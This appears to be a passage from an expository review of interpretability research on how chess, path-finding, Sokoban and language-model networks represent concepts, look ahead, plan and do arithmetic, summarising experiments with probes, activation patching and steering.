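Every probe starts from a concept already defined, usually as a short piece of code. This favours facts about the current position over plans. For instance, Jiao and colleagues' 172 concepts don't include plans of several moves or long-term judgements. In AlphaZero, most probe scores stopped rising halfway through the network, which McGrath and colleagues take as a sign that their concepts mainly describe the earlier blocks. When they broke the activations into components without labels, most components in the later blocks remained unexplained.

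In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not yet have. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. From AlphaZero's search tree for each position, they took the line it chose and some worse lines it rejected. They then looked for a vector *v*, a list of weights like those of a probe, that gives a higher weighted sum for the activations along the chosen line than for those along the rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison. Of the vectors that met these conditions, they used the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

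Many such vectors describe a single position or a familiar idea, so the researchers filtered them. For each vector, they found other positions that met the same conditions and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on them. Before training, this version had to choose the same move as the full version in fewer than a fifth of these positions, a requirement that removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers kept a concept only if training then improved the earlier version's choices on new positions of the same kind, and they compared the results with training on random positions. A further filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, because patterns of activation from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

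Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Out of 12 puzzles, three grandmasters improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 correct answers. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

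Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. This is a large improvement for players at their level, but the sample is tiny, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four had studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group that studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have encouraged them to look for stranger moves, and that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty.

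Such concepts are hard to describe, as one puzzle shows. A grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakened the position of Black's king, which made it worthwhile several moves later for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king with a quiet queen move. The researchers describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but say it is unclear exactly what the two positions have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

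## Do chess networks look ahead before choosing a move?

Most of the concepts researchers have probed for describe the current position on the board. A chess player who sacrifices a knight usually has a later move in mind. A policy network that finds the same sacrifice in one forward pass might also represent later moves, or it might recognise the sacrifice from the arrangement of the pieces, as experienced players often do.

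Look-ahead is easier to demonstrate than search. Researchers only have to find a representation of a future move in one line of play and show that it affects the present choice. To demonstrate search, they also have to show that the network represents several lines, scores each one and compares the scores. A network would look ahead without searching if it followed one promising line and fell back on a safe move whenever that line failed.

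### The Leela network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off the tree search that normally surrounds the network, so it had to choose each move in a single forward pass. A Lichess bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached a rating above 2600, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

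The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its input tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and it has a list of 768 numbers for each square. In each layer, attention heads add information copied from other squares to each list, and a set of neurons adds the results of calculations made for each square separately. After the last layer, the network calculates a score for each move from two of the lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for its target square, where it lands. For example, the score for moving a rook from d4 to h4 depends directly only on the final lists for d4 and h4.

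This layout helps researchers because information about a square tends to stay in that square's list. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves as it does present ones, in the lists of the squares involved.

Leela learned to predict the results of tree searches run by an earlier version of the network. Looking ahead would help with this task, but a network can learn to predict what a search will choose without copying how the search works.

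### Patching one puzzle

In one of the puzzles, White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook move is White's second move and the third half-move in the line. Does the network's choice of the knight move depend on anything it has computed about h4?

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out:

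1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. They run it on a slightly altered position, in which the knight move no longer works, and store all the activations.
3. They run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer they replace the list for one square with the list for the same square from the altered position.
4. They let the remaining layers finish the calculation and see how far the probability of the knight move has changed.

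If the probability falls sharply, the replaced list contained information that the network needed and that differed in the altered position. The researchers repeat this for all 960 combinations of square and layer in each puzzle.

They measure the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right move. For example, if the log odds fall by 1.88, a probability of 50 per cent falls to 13 per cent.

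The altered position in this puzzle differs from the original only at h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king. In an early layer, replacing the list for h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because information about the change has had little chance to reach other squares. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from g6, whose list directly determines the score for the knight move. But in the middle layers, the largest effect comes from h4. That square is the same in both positions, so the network must have moved information about the change to h4.

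Most alterations would be much less informative. If the researchers added a black pawn that could capture on g6, the knight move would fail for an obvious reason, and patching would mainly show how the network detects attacked squares. They therefore used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, to find subtler changes. For each puzzle, a program tries adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square, which produces a few hundred candidates. It keeps those that reduce Leela's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent but hardly reduce the weak network's. It discards changes that make the position much better for the player, since the right move might then lose probability only because an even better one has appeared. It then picks the remaining change that affects the weak network's move probabilities least.

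### The third half-move

Jenner and colleagues did this analysis on about 22,500 puzzles. Replacing the list for the third half-move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. Apart from that square, the first half-move's target and the altered square, 61 squares remain, and the largest effect among them in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

The squares of the second half-move, the opponent's reply, did not have a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the best reply may usually be obvious, or that removing information about it may not make the first move look any worse. In the example, the network would hardly rate the knight sacrifice lower if it lost the information about Black's capture.

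Information stored on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches the list for g6 or for the square the knight leaves. To find the route, the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching one head, L12H12 (named for its layer and number), had a much larger average effect than patching any other. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which determine how much information it copies from each square to each other square. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12's table was for copying from the third half-move's target to the first half-move's target (h4 to g6 in the example).

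They then set this single entry to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that one entry matters so much when the network has about 1.5 million attention entries in a forward pass. The timing is also consistent with looking ahead, because the third half-move's target is important in layers 10 and 11, and the first half-move's target dominates after layer 12. However, removing the entry has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so the network must often have other routes or other ways of finding the move.

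Other heads copy information between squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The rook heads would be a natural way for the network to examine the consequences of putting a rook on h4. The researchers tested this idea on puzzles that continue beyond the third half-move. They stopped the heads for the relevant type of piece from copying information out of the square it would move to, except back to the square it would come from. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect.

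They also trained a probe to find the third half-move. A linear probe looks at one set of activations, but this task involves a relation between two squares, so they used a bilinear probe, which gives each square *y* the score

(*Uh*<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*Vh*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *c*

Here *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list for the first half-move's target, *h*<sub>*y*</sub> is the list for the candidate square, and *c* is a constant. The tables of weights *U* and *V* each turn 768 numbers into 32. The dot means multiplying the two results number by number and adding up the products. An attention head uses a similar calculation to set how much to copy between two squares. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece starts from.

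On puzzles held back from training, the probe's accuracy reached 92 per cent after layer 12. (The paper describes this as accuracy for the third half-move in its text and for the target square in a graph caption.) The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the accuracy depended at least partly on what the trained network had learned. The probe alone doesn't show that the network uses the future move, but patching shows that the square where the probe finds that move also affects the present choice.

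### What the choice of puzzles limits

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 2.5 per cent. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent, because simple patterns might then be enough to solve it. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent. If Leela had chosen a different move, they would not have known which future moves to look for. Finally, the weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, because nobody could reliably predict the third half-move if the opponent had several plausible replies.

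These filters use only the networks' outputs, so they could not have selected puzzles for having important activations on a particular square. Jenner and colleagues also say they did not adjust the thresholds to improve their results. The selection is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect at h4 and similar squares.

But the choice of puzzles limits how far the findings apply. They do not show how often Leela looks ahead in a typical game, where many positions contain no forcing tactics, and the researchers do not claim that it always does. The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The effects were generally weaker when the two squares differed. In these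 puzzles, zeroing the single entry of L12H12 even had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, which suggests that the head may do something else there.

### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh half-moves. Cruz writes that the network can process positions "up to seven moves ahead", but counts moves by both players and includes the one about to be played. The seventh is the player's own fourth move, six half-moves after the one being chosen. A chess player would normally call four moves by one side and three replies a four-move combination.

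The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. In one group of longer puzzles, Cruz's probes identified the target square of the third half-move more accurately than that of the fifth. Accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz considers the seventh half-move close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the first three half-moves land, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. In a "112" puzzle, the first two half-moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice, while in a "123" puzzle all three land on different squares. L12H12 was much more important for 112 puzzles than for the other groups. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more when all three half-moves landed on the same square, and no single head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles. Another head,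 L12H17, seemed to help in longer puzzles, particularly those that did not end in checkmate, whereas L12H12 was more important in those that did.

The network therefore seems to have different mechanisms for different kinds of tactics, but some of them may be reusable. Cruz found a similar pattern of effects whether a capture and follow-up came at half-moves one to three or three to five. In 11223 puzzles, for example, the opponent's fourth half-move captures on the square where the third landed, and the player then moves to a new square. Patching the fifth half-move's target had a strong effect in these puzzles, but barely any in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth half-move lands on the same square as the fourth. From this, Cruz hypothesizes that the network has general mechanisms for such sequences instead of a separate one for each distance into the future.

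### Two lines at once

Leela might look ahead only along the line it is going to play. To test this, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, A and B. Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. The two lines had different target squares for the first and third half-moves.

Damaging the information on the target square of B's first half-move made Leela more likely to play A, which is unsurprising because that square directly affects the score for B. But damaging the information on the target square of B's third half-move also often made Leela more likely to play A, and damaging the same information for A often made it more likely to play B. L12H12 seemed to copy information within each line separately, from the third half-move to the first. These results are good evidence that the network can represent parts of two future lines in the same forward pass.

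It is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. The network could score each move independently and compare them only when it converts the scores to probabilities, as every policy network does. Cruz did not identify a score for the position at the end of either line, or a part of the network that chooses the better score.

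### Solutions that disappear

Even where look-ahead affects a move's probability, it may not determine which move the network chooses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; fuller analysis in the 2026 revision) reports thousands of puzzles in which the right move ranked first in the middle layers but not in the final output. The paper studies the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, though it gives the size as about 95 million parameters. Most of the experiments use the original version, which also receives the preceding positions of the game, whereas Jenner and colleagues retrained the network to work without those positions.

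Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that reads out a move before the network has finished. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers for each square, so a researcher can stop after any layer, replace everything the later layers would add with zeros, and pass the lists to the network's normal output part. Leela also rescales the lists after each addition, and Sandmann and colleagues kept these rescaling steps when they zeroed the additions. This gives a probability for every legal move after each layer.

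Such early readouts may not mean anything, because the output part learned to work with the final lists. To check, the researchers let the readouts play against one another. They number the layers from 0 to 14. When each readout always played its most probable move, ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,082 after layer 10. They then climbed to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. The late rise comes at about the depth where L12H12 acts, though the ratings alone do not show that this head contributes to it.

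In one puzzle, similar to the knight sacrifice on g6, Black has to give up a knight on g3 so that a rook can give checkmate on h6. Readouts from the early layers favoured captures. The knight sacrifice led after layer 6 with 27 per cent, but a queen check that loses the queen overtook it in layers 9 and 10. After layer 12, moving the rook to h6 too soon, before the sacrifice, led with 52 per cent. The complete network gave the knight sacrifice 88 per cent.

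In other puzzles, the right move was Leela's top choice after some layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these, which they call "forgotten puzzles", after searching the full Lichess collection for difficult puzzles with nearly forced replies, much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They also required Leela to give the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier ones had been played, so the network could at least continue the winning line.

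In one of these, Black can win by giving up a rook on g4. The sacrifice had a probability of 88 per cent after layer 10 and 61 per cent after layer 13, but only 12 per cent in the final output. Leela's first choice, at 40 per cent, was a rook check on f1, which leads to a roughly equal position. The network's value output gave Black a 97.9 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 73.6 per cent chance of losing after the check.

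In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the one after the move Leela chose. But this difference appeared only when the researchers ran the network on the later positions. The average win probability was 21.6 per cent for the original position and 75.6 per cent for the position after the right move. Any look-ahead the network did from the original position was therefore not enough for either of its outputs to reflect the win.

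### Look-ahead that loses

The network's middle layers could arrive at the correct move by luck, since about 78 per cent of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles were captures, and early layers often favour captures anyway. Sandmann and colleagues therefore used these puzzles to repeat Jenner and colleagues' experiments.

Patching the target square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9 per cent of the testable puzzles, the effect was larger than that of 95 per cent of patches to random squares. Probes identified the third half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 still lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases.

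The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether the intermediate solution needs this information. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. When they removed the single entry in L12H12, the right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed all the head's other entries. When they also removed the corresponding entry from a head in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent. Removing each head's largest other entry had this effect in only 7.5 per cent. The figures of 29.9 and 44.4 per cent are lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes. They show that the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead in many of these puzzles, but they don't show this for the full set of 8,648.

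Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture, in 68.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved giving up material. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety. Suppose a layer gives a 60 per cent probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40 per cent to a move that reduces it by 10. Its average preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10, or 8 points. Early and middle layers put more weight on moves that made threats and exposed the enemy king, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

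The researchers then tried to reverse this preference by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations during a forward pass. They used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a direction in the activations that would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering in that direction at layer 13 recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously got wrong, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

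This supports the idea that a preference for safety suppresses many solutions, but puzzle answers are often sacrifices and attacks, so anything that makes the network play more aggressively should help it find them. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the set of 10,000 that no layer had solved before, and in those cases it cannot have been restoring an answer that an earlier layer had found. Sandmann and colleagues have not found the components that implement the preference, and Stockfish's terms may describe it only roughly.

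Training on the forgotten puzzles would have rewarded Leela for finding the solutions. When the researchers ran the tree search that produces its training targets on these puzzles, the search gave the right move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. It is more plausible that caution is usually correct and the network applies it too widely than that training taught it to avoid these particular moves. The last layer still improves Leela's play a great deal, as the jump from 1,670 to 2,268 shows.

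### Why finding a procedure does not settle the behaviour

The look-ahead mechanism was active and raised the probability of the rook sacrifice, but other parts of the network lowered it by more. Every layer adds to the same lists, so one contribution can outweigh another without switching it off. Someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move.

Engineers face less of this problem when they identify an adder in a chip, because they can trace its output wires and determine exactly when another circuit selects or ignores the sum. In Leela, a researcher would have to know how strongly each contribution counts for or against a move in a given position, and no one has a complete account of this. If Leela misses a checkmate, it may still have computed one, since 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles have lines that end in mate.

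Look-ahead can thus affect a move's probability without determining which move the network chooses. This may not matter much for the full engine, because the tree search outside the network usually recovers discarded solutions if it has enough time. But when the policy network plays alone, no search corrects its choice, so the difference can decide the game.

### Look-ahead, patterns and search

The three studies are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some tactical positions. The probe can identify future moves, patching shows that the squares involved in those moves affect the current choice, and L12H12 is at least one route for that effect. But Cruz acknowledges that such experiments cannot show whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

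In the knight sacrifice, a network could need information about the third half-move without ever working through the line. It might have memorised a tactical pattern: if the enemy king is in the corner, the queen covers its escape and a rook can reach the h-file, play the knight to g6. To recognise when the pattern works, the network would still have to compute whether the rook can reach h4 and whether anything blocks its path to the king. Patching h4 would interfere with this computation, and a probe could learn that h4 is the rook's future square.

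The network uses the same components in different positions, which is evidence against it being a large collection of separate patterns. L12H12 serves many different puzzles, the heads for knights, bishops and rooks help whichever square those pieces will land on, and similar effects appear at later half-moves. But different heads matter for checkmates, captures and other sequences, so the network does not seem to have one general procedure for all tactics. It probably has shared machinery for following forcing lines and many specialised rules for when to use it.

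A useful experiment would be to train a network on plenty of examples of the individual moves in a tactical combination, but none of the combination itself. A network with a general look-ahead procedure should be able to join the moves together, whereas one that relied on memorised patterns would have no pattern for that combination. None of the three studies did this, and retraining a network as large as Leela would take a lot of computation.

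The evidence for search is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues say they tested only a single line of moves. Cruz's experiment adds a second line but doesn't show that the network scores and compares lines, as a minimax program does. None of these studies shows that the network gives a first move the value of the opponent's best reply, which is the central step of minimax.

With that step, raising the value of a reply can change White's choice only if Black would otherwise play that reply. In the earlier tree with four final positions, Black can answer move A with a reply worth +3 to White or one worth −1, while move B is worth 0. Changing the +3 to +5 should not affect White's choice, because Black would not play it. Changing the −1 to +2 should make White switch from B to A. If researchers could find Leela's representations of two replies and alter them separately, they could look for the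 same asymmetry. They would need positions in which the opponent has more than one serious reply, but Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues filtered those positions out.

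## Has a learned planning procedure been traced through a whole network?

Researchers have traced learned planning procedures much further in small networks that solve single-player puzzles simpler than chess.

### Finding a path in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a network that finds paths in trees of 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the tree's connections, each as a parent followed by its child, and then names a goal and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. For a smaller tree with the connections 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 3→6, and node 5 as the goal, the right output would be 1, 2, 5.

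At node 1, the network has to choose between 2 and 3, and the connections from node 1 do not show which one leads to 5. Starting at the goal is easier, because a node can have several children but only one parent. The parent of 5 is 2, and the parent of 2 is 1. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same kind of task, describes finding the forward path as tracing the path back from the goal and then reversing it. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has to trace the path back within a single forward pass, before it outputs the next node.

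The network is a transformer with 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. In the first layer, the head copies each parent to the position of its child, so that one list of numbers describes the whole connection. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In each of the five later layers, the head finds the connection that leads to the current node and copies that node's parent to the final position, so the network can climb at most five steps.

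This account predicts what each head outputs. The head in layer 3, for example, should output the node two steps above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced its output with the same head's output for a different tree that had the same node in that place. If the account is right, the replacement should make no difference. They scored the result as

(*L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>) / (*L*<sub>model</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>)

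where the three values of *L* are the prediction errors of the altered network, of random guessing and of the original network. If random guessing has an error of 2.8, the original network 0 and the altered network 0.1, the score is 96 per cent. For paths of up to five steps, the scores were close to 100 per cent. This method, called causal scrubbing, is stricter than ordinary activation patching, because it tests what a component represents as well as whether it matters.

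For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once and joins the resulting pieces of path. It stores the extra pieces at input positions whose original information it no longer needs. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these positions, the network handled paths of up to four steps as well as before but did worse on longer ones, especially those beyond five steps. As a fallback, the last two heads also favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since any other child is a dead end unless it is the goal.

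The network found the complete path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training. It was trained on shuffled lists of connections, but the detailed analysis covers only inputs that list them from the leaves upwards. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the network seemed to use similar mechanisms for other orders.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull one, so a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares.

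*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the type of network that later researchers analyzed. The network's designers deliberately gave it no planning algorithm, and it had no simulator for trying out moves. Training rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and penalized it slightly for each step.

The network has three layers, which it runs three times before every move, and keeps its memory from one move to the next. Each layer's memory has 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer mainly uses the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, and applies the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board.

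The network's behaviour suggested that it was planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a plain-language account of this research, describes a level that the network made unsolvable when it had to move immediately but solved after extra thinking steps. But extra computation could help for reasons other than planning, so the behaviour alone does not show how the network chooses its moves.

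### Reading and editing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for two concepts in the network's memory: the direction from which the player will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could label a square only after the level ended, by checking what the network went on to do.

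Linear probes predicted both concepts far better from the memory than from the raw board. A probe needed only the 32 numbers for the square in question, and adding those for the eight neighbouring squares barely improved its predictions. The network therefore stores its plan for a square at that square's position in the memory.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes developed over the network's repeated computations. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

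They then edited the plans in levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at the squares of the short route, and the weights for the long route's first move at the square where it starts. With edits to the player's route, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. With edits to a box's route, it did so in 56 per cent of cases for the first layer, 73 for the second and 81 for the third. Adding random vectors of similar size worked in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for the boxes.

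The edits marked only one direction on the long route, so the network had to compute most of that route itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses the plan to choose its actions. The evidence for how it builds the plan was weaker, because it came mainly from watching the arrows appear.

### From the plan to the weights

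In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights of another network of the same type construct its plan. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many could be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number at a square means the network plans to push a box right from there.

They classed 59 channels as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Another eight mainly mark targets, and eight more hold the next move. The remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

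The network builds a path as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Other kernels extend these beginnings by one square at a time. If a box will move right from one square, it will then be on the next square to the right, so a forward kernel activates "box right" there. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, from which the box could have come.
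3. Turning kernels pass the activation to another direction, for example from "right" to "down". Their weights are smaller, so the network usually turns only when it cannot continue straight ahead.
4. Targets and obstacles add negative numbers, which stop a path from growing past them.

The same kernels also remove bad paths, because they carry negative values along a path as well as positive ones. In one level, a path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path until the other branch at the junction became stronger. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

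They repeated this test on moments in 512 levels when a planned square next to a square with a negative value suddenly lost more than half its activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels, which cover pushes roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead, but in only 49 per cent for short-term channels. They note that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses.

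One of these is competition between directions. When two directions are active on the same square, they suppress each other until only the stronger is left. In a level with two equally short routes, cutting the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can store the fact that a second box will later cross the same square in a different direction.

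The player's channels copy the boxes' paths, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind a box to push it, and add the player's route to the box. Further channels pick out the next move and spread it over the whole grid for the output part to read. Editing these further channels changed the network's move in 99.7 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues found that later parts of Leela can override a solution that look-ahead supports, so finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to explain its move. In the Sokoban network, the researchers also traced how the plan leads to the move.

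### How much the account explains

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the path channels matter by erasing what those channels had carried over from the previous move, though the network could still recompute them from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels hold most of the long-term plan, but these figures don't measure how much of the network's behaviour the account can predict.

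Large levels test the account's predictions. The network trained only on grids of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls, and on much larger grids its path activations faded before the two ends of a path could meet. The account therefore predicts that strengthening the weights that maintain and extend the paths should help. Multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level and raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. The researchers had to read the moves with a small probe because the original output part fits only the training size. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

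Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The procedure is therefore not specific to one training run.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. It does not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They also left the cell state, one part of the network's memory, out of most of their analysis, although disabling it at the start of each move lowered the share of solved levels by 21 per cent.

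### Search and evaluation in the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things that a search needs. The chess column below is for an ordinary alpha-beta engine.

| Part of a search | Written chess engine | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Positions on the board | Squares marked in the path channels |
| Results of moves | Rules of chess in the code | Extension kernels and negative values at obstacles |
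| What to examine next | Move ordering and pruning | Straight paths before turns, from both ends |
| Choice between lines | Evaluation and minimax | Competition between activations |

The first three parts are part of the search, and the strength of a path's activation serves as its evaluation. Targets strengthen the activation, obstacles weaken it, and the network chooses the path with the stronger activation. The same numbers represent a path and how good it is, whereas a chess engine uses a separate piece of code to score the position at the end of each line of moves.

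This evaluation differs slightly from the one that training rewarded. Each step slightly reduces the network's reward, so a shorter path should score higher, but the activations do not record a path's length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares. When they set the memory so that both routes were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. Short paths normally win because they take less time to connect. The network's preference for them is therefore implicit, like the tendency of Dennett's chess program to move its queen early.

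Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. This conclusion depends partly on accepting the path activations as a measure of value, and the researchers acknowledge that these activations differ from the usual kind of value measure in several ways.

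### Arithmetic by partial rules

A network can also solve a problem without following a procedure that anyone would teach. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of its results are for Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters.

Using activation patching, they found a subnetwork that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on such prompts, by a measure based on the right answer's score. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, are enough to produce the answer.

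Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then only 158 is favoured by all three.

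Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then disabled the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy started at about 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which the rule applied, and usually by less on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to a particular prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that did not apply.

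The model's mistakes also fit this picture. On average, prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The mistakes therefore came from rules that failed to respond or gave the right answer too little weight, rather than from a lack of rules.

### Telling a procedure from a collection of rules

Like the many neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' account, the Sokoban network's extension kernels apply simple rules, such as "if a box goes right from here, continue right from the next square". The kernels form a procedure because the result of each application becomes the input to the next, so the same few kernels can build paths of many lengths and shapes. Those neurons instead each add to the score for an answer, and the order doesn't matter.

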